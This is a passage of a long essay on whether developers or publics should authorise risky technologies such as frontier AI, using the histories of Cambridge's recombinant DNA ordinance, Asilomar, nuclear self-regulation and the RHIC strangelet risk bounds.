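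Career incentives can have the same effect. A manager who ignores a remote danger will probably never see it happen, while one who delays a project faces the consequences at once. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, who chaired Brookhaven's physics department, wrote that he would deny the use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. Johnson infers that a physicist who took a disaster scenario seriously could have expected to suffer for it.

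A sincere expert can shut other people out of a decision that puts them at risk. In 1942, Enrico Fermi was building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, knew that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster, but he did not tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, about the experiment. Compton later explained that Hutchins, a lawyer, could only have said no, "and this answer would have been wrong". The reactor ran safely, but a right to be consulted is worth little if experts respect it only when they expect approval.

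Johnson does not measure how often self-assessment fails, and some of his examples show only ordinary error. Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer both wrongly dismissed nuclear fission in the 1930s, before either had a bomb project to protect. The Department of Energy and its predecessors are stronger evidence against self-assessment. While regulating themselves, they buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. In 1974 Congress gave commercial reactors an independent regulator, but left most of the government's own nuclear research outside that regulator's control.

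### What a court could review

Johnson proposes letting people challenge such projects in court. American law gives them little opportunity, because nobody can sue a federal agency unless the government has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for damages but not orders to stop a project, and it excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. But when opponents sued in 1997 to stop the launch of NASA's Cassini spacecraft, the judge could ask only whether NASA had considered everything it was required to, not whether the launch was unreasonably dangerous. The Administrative Procedure Act might permit a fuller review, but Johnson thinks judges could easily avoid giving one.

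He argues that judges can usefully review a risk assessment without redoing the science. They can look for signs of self-interest or haste. They can also ask how new the underlying theory is, how long the chain of argument is, how reliable the data are and how often past assurances in the field have proved correct. Courts already stop dangerous activities before anyone is hurt. In 1946 a federal appeals court barred a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that supported the ground under a railway, although it accepted that the odds might be against a disaster.

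A private AI company does not have the government's immunity, so a court could in principle issue the same kind of order against it. But the people at risk would have to find out what the company was building and persuade a judge before training ended. They would be much better placed to do this if the company were required to disclose its plans.

The conflict of interest is probably at least as strong in a company as in an agency, since investors expect a return. Johnson thinks agencies can protect the public well when they are judging somebody else's project, so his argument is not an objection to regulators in general.

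### Power without a check

Even a developer with sound judgement and no conflict of interest would hold great power over other people. In political philosophy, republicans (who need not support any party of that name) object to such power even when its holder uses it kindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave master who mostly leaves his slaves alone but could whip them whenever he liked. Republicans deny that these slaves are free, because they define freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your life. Philip Pettit, who gave the idea that name in 1997, wants institutions that limit the master's power, because even a kind master could interfere whenever he chose.

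Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. On a democratic account, the people subject to it must share in controlling it. A voluntary safety policy that a company can rewrite at will fails both tests. An American law that firmly bound the company might pass the procedural test for people everywhere, but people in other countries would have had no say in it, so on the democratic account the company would still dominate them.

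Republicans apply this idea to private power, including that of employers whose workers cannot afford to leave and the control that family law once gave husbands over wives. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the concern to AI companies and recommends giving users more control over the algorithms they deal with. But that would do little to protect someone who could be harmed by a dangerous model without ever using it.

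It is less clear that an accident counts as domination. Unlike a slave master, a company that trains a dangerous model does not choose its victims or try to control them. To count such an accident as domination, republicans would have to treat knowingly exposing people to serious danger as a form of interference. That seems reasonable, but it goes beyond their usual examples. Some critics also say that non-domination is only another name for security against interference. If they are right, non-domination adds little to the right against risk.

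Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives and choices when they cannot do the same to you. He avoids the republican ideal because he thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and instead asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A good purpose answers only the first of these questions. To use power legitimately, a person must also stay within narrow limits, follow rules that people know in advance, and be open to challenge and removal. They must also have the authority to use it, which Lazar denies that competence alone confers. He thinks the authority to govern others has to come from democratic authorisation.

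Lazar adds that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether these conditions hold. Suppose a town appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. If one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you cannot tell whether he is a real constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over you. An AI company that asks people to trust a secret safety review puts them in a similar position.

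Lazar's standards are strictest for states, but he also applies them to private bodies when the stakes are comparably high and the body governs people, meaning that it sets and enforces norms. A social media company governs when it decides what users may post, and an AI company governs when it decides which requests its model will refuse. Training a model sets no rules for anyone, so Lazar's account fits deployment better than development. The account can be extended to development because he counts even the risk of wrongful interference as a threat to liberty. Supporters of a prior safety requirement could also argue that a company governs when it decides how much danger everyone else must live with.

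### The principles of a former OpenAI researcher

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, approached the same problem from inside a company. He worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, which studied how to control systems more capable than their makers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do roughly most of what a person can. He calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options could lead to disaster, and he drew up eight principles:

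- Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow.
- Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
- When racing a competitor, write down the conditions under which you would stop.
- Keep checking how close the race really is.
- Weigh how bad it would be for the competitor to win against the dangers of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation.
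- Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
- Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

Saunders says that at least some of the people making the decision should have no conflict of interest. He would not rely on a company's safety staff for this, because people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe struggle to think critically about how it could go wrong. He also wants independent reviewers to examine the case for going ahead. He tentatively suggests that the benefits might need to be ten times the costs, since a small surplus could easily come from a mistake in the calculation.

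Saunders began to form these principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models. The highest risk level, "Critical", included models that could help cause millions of deaths. According to Saunders, the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a model, and a senior executive asked staff whether they could not imagine wanting to release one. He and several colleagues objected, and the company promised not to release models at the two highest levels unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive still made the final decision and could overrule the internal advisory group, and the framework did not make clear whether outsiders would have any role.

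This account comes from one employee who resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, and it describes the policy during his time there. It shows that internal criticism can improve a company's rules, and how much such criticism depends on the people in charge. Saunders's own principles have a similar weakness if they remain voluntary, because a developer that seeks as much authority as "circumstances allow" decides for itself how much that is.

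### Expertise, secrecy and rivals

Developers can fairly reply that they know the most, but expertise mainly helps with estimating how likely a harm is, and they can give that evidence to someone else. Whether the risk is worth taking is partly a question of values, on which an engineer has no special standing. An ignorant examiner, though, could block a harmless project or approve a dangerous one, and Compton thought he should not ask a lawyer to judge a question of nuclear physics. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people normally have authority over you if you would act better by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. A regulator with no technical staff might fail that test.

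Disclosure can also be dangerous. Suppose a few scientists have learned how to make HIV spread through the air and must decide whether to publish. They cannot ask the public without revealing the secret. The curse applies here too, since each additional person they consult might decide to publish. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists could imagine how a majority would vote if it knew the facts, but the scientists would still be relying on their own judgement.

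Saunders replies that fear of leaks should not settle every argument. He would require a specific threat based on actual intelligence, and he notes that developers can ask for views on hypothetical cases long before they arise. Lazar's requirement also does not demand full disclosure. Citizens need to know whether the right people are deciding under proper rules, but they do not need every technical detail. A small group of outside examiners could keep a dangerous method secret while their powers, membership and procedures remained public. The public would still have to trust the examiners, but would no longer rely on the developer's word alone.

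The hardest reply to answer is that a careful developer who waits may be overtaken by a careless one. Suppose that winning a race is worth *W* to a company and losing it is worth *L*, and that a catastrophe costing the company *C* has the same probability *q* whoever wins. The company can expect *W* − *qC* if it goes ahead and wins, and *L* − *qC* if it waits and a rival wins. The difference is *W* − *L*, which does not depend on the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds in a formal model that when a disaster would strike every competitor equally, its size does not affect whether they decide to wait.

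The calculation explains why companies race, but it is a poor defence of a developer that claims to be safer than its rivals. If that claim is true, the risk depends on who wins, and the developer should have to show that joining the race lowers the total danger rather than just speeding everyone up. Winning may also protect the world less than the developer hopes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several separate catastrophic risks, and that making systems do what their designers intend would remove only one. People could still misuse the systems, or gradually hand over control to them.

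A developer that says it must race is also relying on its own judgement about its rivals. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one, so he shared the idea with other scientists. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project, but left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

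## How a public can authorise a risky technology

If developers should not make these decisions alone, and nobody can ask each person at risk for permission, that permission has to come from a procedure that those people have good reason to accept even when they dislike the result.

### Four ways to give permission

A favourable opinion poll tells a company something about public opinion, but it does not authorise the company to endanger people. Suppose 70% of people tell a pollster that they would like a company to build a powerful new AI model. They have probably heard no evidence about the model, the pollster chose the question, and they cannot attach conditions or take back their answer if something goes wrong. A legislature, by contrast, can validly approve a project that most voters dislike, because voters gave it the power to decide and can remove its members at the next election.

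| Procedure | Who takes part | What they see | What they can refuse | How the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Elected legislators | Hearings, staff reports, lobbying | A whole technology, or any use of it | The legislature votes again |
| Agency acting under a statute | Appointed officials and their technical staff | Developers' files and premises | Particular projects, on grounds that the statute allows | Officials rewrite the rules or withdraw a permit |
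| Citizens' panel | A few residents, chosen by lot or by officials | Weeks or months of testimony | Usually nothing, since it only recommends | The body that appointed the panel recalls it or overrules it |
| Popular vote | Everyone who turns out | The campaign | The proposal on the ballot | Voters or legislators decide again |

Legislators can forbid a technology, but they cannot inspect every reactor or AI model, so they usually write general duties into a statute and leave individual cases to an agency. The agency's officials can examine each case in far more detail, but they have only the authority that the statute gives them. If the statute requires them only to keep people "safe", the officials end up deciding how much danger the public must accept.

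Members of a citizens' panel can spend months on a subject that a busy legislator might study for an afternoon. But other citizens did not choose them and cannot vote them out, which is a good reason for panels to advise an elected body rather than decide for it.

A popular vote includes far more people but lets them answer only yes or no. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. They could not ask for another design or site, and the money had already been spent. A no vote before construction would have saved the money, though voters would have had less to examine.

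Governments can combine these procedures. In the 1970s, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used an elected council, a board of residents and a health department to set the terms on which scientists could splice genes in the city. Shortly before, the scientists had tried to settle the matter among themselves.

### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

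Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms, often by putting a foreign gene into bacteria, which copy the gene as they multiply. In 1971, the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment that combined SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object, because he feared that the combination might escape and cause cancer in people. Berg's group dropped the experiment, and in 1974 he and other scientists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the experiments that worried them most.

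The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume the research (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute that followed. The scientists adopted a containment scheme, which the NIH turned into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, little more than an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which had airlocks, showers, and treatment of waste and outgoing air. Biological containment meant using weakened strains that would probably die outside the laboratory.

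Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on the lessons of Asilomar for gene editing, adds that the organisers deliberately kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda and that nobody from the developing world attended. The participants discussed accidental escapes from laboratories but not the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which later led to bitter disputes over genetically modified crops.

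Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. That is a fair defence of the containment rules, which drew on knowledge few outsiders had. But the critics also wanted a say in which risks were discussed.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, defends the 1975 Asilomar meeting in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He concedes that the invitation list was narrow, but he thinks it was prudent to deliberate first because nobody at the time had a firm basis for estimating the danger. He estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. He attributes much of the trouble to an oversight in the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision as evidence came in.

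The scientists needed nobody's permission to pause their own experiments. Their decision among themselves that it was safe enough to start again was harder to justify, because it exposed other people to risk.

### Cambridge calls a halt

In February 1976, Harvard placed a small classified advertisement in a local newspaper, inviting the public to a meeting about its plan to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*), and few people came. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, which has restricted entry and is kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings so that air flows in and not out. Several of Harvard's own biologists thought this too dangerous for a crowded city. In June, the *Boston Phoenix* put their argument on its front page, and it caught the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

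The city council held hearings on June 23 and July 7 before overflowing audiences. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that opposed the research, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Less hazardous recombinant DNA experiments continued at both universities, although some later accounts describe a ban on all such work.

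The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter announcing it, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral residents, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds. He chose nine residents instead:

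- the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chairman
- a physician specialising in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a policy programme at Tufts University

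Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, took over as chairman of the eight remaining members.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health in Cambridge. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, take questions from residents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. Its members met every two weeks for over four months and heard 75 hours of testimony, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Krimsky later wrote that board members noticed how often scientists defended the research with analogies and extrapolations instead of data.

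The board reported in December and recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. It said that seeking knowledge did not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research both admired the report. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported that George Wald, an opponent, praised the board's "sober judgement" and that Matthew Meselson, a supporter, objected to only one precaution.

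A board like this depends heavily on whoever appoints it. Park and Thacher, who wrote for Science for the People magazine, were pleased with much of the result but warned that other cities could not count on having a manager who would choose members so well. They also regretted that the narrow question kept the board from asking who would profit from genetic engineering and who would lose from it. The board had a member with prior sympathies, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. The board's authority came mainly from the council, which could reject its advice and had to answer to voters.

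On February 7, 1977, Vellucci proposed a total ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's recommendations, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the rules through the council, said the city could not stop the research, and that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb (quoted in Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

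### What the ordinance required

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) made the NIH guidelines, which had been conditions for receiving federal grants, binding on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. It also added several duties:

- An institution had to write a manual of all its safety procedures, submit it to the city for review and train all its laboratory staff.
- The institution's own safety committee had to include a representative of the technicians and at least one outsider whom the city's Health Policy Board had approved.
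- Scientists doing P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to test the engineered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to find out whether any were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed every research proposal and visited the laboratories. Its members were the health commissioner, the head of the Health Policy Board and at least three people appointed by the city manager. The city could fine a violator $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments. If the NIH later relaxed its containment rules for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it took effect in Cambridge. The city could therefore rely on federal expertise without automatically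 accepting looser federal rules.

This was a prior safety requirement on a small scale, since scientists had to satisfy the procedures before they made the organisms. People disagreed about how burdensome it was. Time's *Doomsday* called the standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate and virologist at MIT, complained to his university that Cambridge prohibited experiments he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed them. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Both views were probably right, because the extra rules greatly affected experiments near the limit but had little effect on routine work.

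### Extending the rules to companies

Private companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, and Congress never passed a law requiring it. The Cambridge ordinance covered anyone who experimented in the city, but it had been written with university laboratories in mind, which usually grew bacteria in volumes under ten litres. To make drugs, companies wanted tanks at least ten times larger.

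In 1980, a young company called Biogen asked to open a laboratory in Cambridge. Its inquiry revealed that the council had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in 1978 while passing another ordinance. The rules were the most closely watched local safety law in the country, and they had lasted about a year. The Biohazards Committee had also lost so many members that by 1979 its chairman said it could no longer enforce anything.

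The city revived the committee and recalled the review board. While questioning Biogen, the board found that many buildings near the proposed site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements, so bacteria from the laboratory might have ended up in people's homes. A board of residents was well placed to find this danger because it depended on the neighbourhood as well as on the biology. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it.

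The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it did not want the city to reconsider its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead of a full public review. In April 1981, it passed the new ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci voting against. The Harvard Crimson reported that companies also had to help pay for the staff who enforced the rules. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

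Accidents still happened. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was harmless, but its president had to take samples from nearby sewers and answer questions from city officials.

The council kept revising the rules. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) required everyone using the technique to have a permit, which the health commissioner renewed each year. The commissioner could revoke it only after a hearing, but could close a laboratory at once if it posed an immediate and severe threat. In 1977, the city committee had to approve each relaxation of the NIH guidelines, but as confidence in the technique grew, the council reversed the default. By 1993, changes in the guidelines took effect in Cambridge unless the commissioner acted within sixty days.

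### Delay and the industry that followed

The halt on P3 experiments lasted about seven months, from July 1976 to February 1977, after the council extended it. It barely delayed Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had P3 laboratories and had to wait. The ordinance itself probably caused more delay than the moratorium. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that the city's rules would hold up his work. He took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, which moved the risk elsewhere without removing it.

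Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, although many people had expected strict rules to drive companies away. Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that 130 biotech companies held permits there. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly setting that anchored the industry.

A second company, the Genetics Institute, had trouble where rules were not settled. In 1981, it tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had never regulated recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen refused a permit, and the company abandoned the site. It then went to Boston, where another neighbourhood protested and the city started writing an ordinance. The company opened a laboratory there, but moved to Cambridge in 1982. Biogen's managers had reasoned similarly. They knew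 that the Cambridge rules were stricter than others, but wrote that "the battle" there had already "been fought", while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Later, banks and landlords asked the city for proof that a company had passed the city's review before lending to it or renting it space.

The Cambridge case suggests that companies can live with demanding rules if they know what the rules are and trust them to last. It doesn't show that the ordinance created the industry. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted a site near Harvard and MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge whatever its rules were. Biotechnology also grew quickly in California, which *The New York Times* attributed in 1982 to lighter regulation.

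The Cambridge case is weaker evidence on whether such a board would catch a real danger. Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or elsewhere, and within a few years experts had largely agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not establish itself in the human gut. The board might have done equally well by luck. Later accounts have also simplified the contrast with Asilomar. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of the interviews that historians recorded at the time, describes how Asilomar came to stand for secrecy and Cambridge for openness, and treats the celebration of Cambridge as a myth too.

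### Public support as a condition for superintelligence

AI had its own Asilomar meeting in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about catastrophic risks, invited researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 voluntary principles. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the organisers repeated the earlier meeting's mistake by letting the people who build a technology define what the public should worry about, and that the process strengthened the industry's control over AI governance. This criticism fits the principles better than it fits the institute's later work. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it published a Statement on Superintelligence that AI companies would find far harder to comply with than the principles.

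The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under it, governments would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal simply required adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. In effect, the signatories want to put the burden of proof on developers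 and give the public a separate power to refuse.

The institute released an American opinion poll with the Statement. Only 5% of respondents supported what it called the status quo of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not endorse the status quo, whatever they preferred instead. The institute was also campaigning for one of the answers. Even so, the margins are wide enough to suggest that many voters would support a law requiring proof of safety.

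The poll does not establish what proof legislators should require, and the Statement does not define "buy-in". If a company spent heavily on advertising and the 64% fell to 40%, the company could claim to have met the condition even though no public body had examined its plans. To prevent that, a statute could define buy-in as approval by the legislature after public hearings, or by referendum, and set how long the permission lasts.

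### Citizens who write the rules

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes giving citizens a direct part in shaping AI models. He starts from a method, developed by the AI company Anthropic, that trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic chose the principles itself. Abiri wants ordinary people to draft them through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and would require every frontier model in the country to be trained on the result. He also envisages special courts to interpret the constitution.

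Abiri thinks this would address two weaknesses in the authority of AI systems. People cannot see why a model reaches a particular decision, but they could at least read and dispute its general principles. The principles would also come from one political community's debates, so its members would have more reason to accept them than rules a company wrote for the whole world. He calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes the training method works as its developers say.

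The proposal deals well with Hansson's complaint that people usually get to accept or reject only a finished plan. But it is mainly about how a model should behave, and much less about whether a company may take the risk of training it. A model with an admirable constitution could still be dangerous if training failed to instil it.

A board like the one in Cambridge could consider that other question. Its members could ask a company for its plans, hear from the company's critics and recommend conditions before training began. Their work would be harder, though. The Cambridge board heard from independent professors and technicians who understood the experiments and opposed them, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Cambridge board also took over four months to judge a single type of laboratory. A board that had to do this for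 every new model would either hold up the whole industry or start approving projects without proper scrutiny. It would be more useful for setting the standards that an agency then applies to each case.

### When the danger is worldwide

During the Cambridge dispute, Daniel Branton, who headed Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge. Visitors came to Harvard from everywhere, he said, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the city's special claim, but his remark also implied that the city could not give permission on everyone else's behalf.

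A local public has a stronger claim to refuse a risky technology than to authorise one. In the 1980s, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a Cambridge ban on testing and storing certain toxic chemicals, although the federal Department of Defense had ordered the work. The residents were protecting themselves and didn't need anyone else's authorisation to do so. But if a technology's danger extends beyond the city, residents who authorise it also accept that danger for people who had no vote.

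The same problem arises for countries. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If they all voted to allow a project that might kill everybody, about 96% of the people at risk would have had no say. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that decisions about altering the human genome must be accountable to humanity as a whole, and the argument applies at least as strongly to a risk of extinction. But if every country had a veto, any one of them could block a project that would benefit the rest, and there is no world legislature to decide by majority.

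National permission is therefore necessary but incomplete. A government could improve it by giving harm to foreigners equal weight in its safety rules, publishing its reasons and inviting other governments to send examiners. Each step would give people abroad some protection or information. A treaty would give their governments a share in the decision, though some governments do not represent their own people.

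### People not yet born

Future people cannot vote, testify or consent to decisions that will affect them, such as changing human DNA in ways that children would inherit. In March 2015, a group of biologists that included Berg and Baltimore, both veterans of the recombinant DNA dispute, proposed a worldwide moratorium on such changes.

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for later generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews and makes recommendations on the decisions of public bodies but cannot overrule them. An official like this can make legislators consider long-term harm. But nobody can check whether future people would agree with the official, and a cautious official might forget that delaying a useful medicine would hurt future people too.

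It is easier to leave future people the means to change course. The Cambridge review board recognised that some harms might take many years to appear, and asked the federal government to keep a register of everyone who worked with recombinant DNA so that researchers could look for illnesses later. In 1993, the city's residents could rewrite the decision made in 1977. This works only for reversible decisions, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority before allowing a project that could cause extinction or release something nobody could recall.

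### What voters cannot see

The Cambridge board held some of its sessions in private. In 1980, companies began voluntarily submitting their plans to the NIH committee, and its members had to decide for the first time whether to close meetings to protect trade secrets. AI companies have trade secrets too, but voters can set conditions without seeing those secrets. For example, they could require that independent examiners find a model unable to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

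Secrecy does more damage when it hides facts that would change the conditions themselves. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a hostile country is close to completing a dangerous system. Voters who knew this might accept a risk they would otherwise reject, or insist on negotiations. Elected representatives with access to the evidence could decide for them, provided the permission expired after a fixed time and the evidence later became public. But the representatives have to know what they are approving. In 1944, officials told a few leaders of Congress what the Manhattan Project was for, and these leaders helped to pass its budget without explaining it to their colleagues. Most members therefore voted for the money without knowing it would pay for an atomic bomb, so they can hardly have authorised the risks of testing one.

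## How much risk is acceptable, and who sets the figure

A public that authorises a risky project also has to decide how much risk to allow, a question usually phrased as "how safe is safe enough?" In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it by looking at the risks people already lived with. By comparing death rates with benefits, he estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. They also seemed to accept more risk when the benefits were larger.

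Starr's method needs a record of past accidents, which a new technology doesn't have. It also assumes that people find a risk acceptable if they have put up with it. When psychologists later asked people directly, many said existing risks were too high. The alternative is for a public body to choose a figure and defend it.

### What a limit has to specify

A usable risk limit specifies a harm, a probability, a period and a population. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American commercial reactors, set goals of this kind in 1986. One goal is that, for the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents, or about one in two million per year.

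Aviation regulators say that any failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that total, so manufacturers cannot prove by test flights that they meet the limit. They calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups.

The number of people exposed matters as much as the risk to each person. If 10,000 people live near a reactor and each has a one in two million chance of being killed by it each year, the expected toll is about one death every 200 years. If eight billion people each faced that risk, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. A limit that protects a plant's neighbours well could therefore be far too loose for a technology that endangers everyone.

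### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists faced a danger of this size in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The fear was that the collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that earlier searches for strangelets at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had found none.

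Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to assess the danger. Their main argument was theoretical. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of their report, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster and explains why each is unlikely. They also looked for evidence in nature. Fast nuclei from space, called cosmic rays, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

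The Moon's survival rules out a large risk but not a small one. Suppose that cosmic rays should have made λ dangerous strangelets on the Moon, on average, over its lifetime. The probability that the Moon would have survived is then

*P*(survival) = e^−λ

Under the report's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, λ would be at least 10,000 and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. If the risk to the Earth were one in 10,000, λ would be about 1 and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The first version of the report still described this second case as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

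A team at CERN used stars instead. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon would fly off so fast that the next nucleus it hit would probably break it up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest and survive. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space too. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10^−19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year for ten years:

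10^−19 × (2 × 10^10) × 10 = 2 × 10^−8

One team put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would destroy the Earth at no more than one chance in 50 million. The team concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

The star argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before reaching a star. They thought either bound could fail only under far-fetched assumptions, and wrote that no bound is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

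### Kent's expected deaths

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge University, asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003, first circulated in 2000) whether bounds like these would be reassuring on their own. He multiplied each probability by the six billion people then alive. The table includes his figures of 120 and 60,000 and applies the same calculation to the other bounds.

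| Bound on the risk from ten years of collisions | Probability | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---:|---:|
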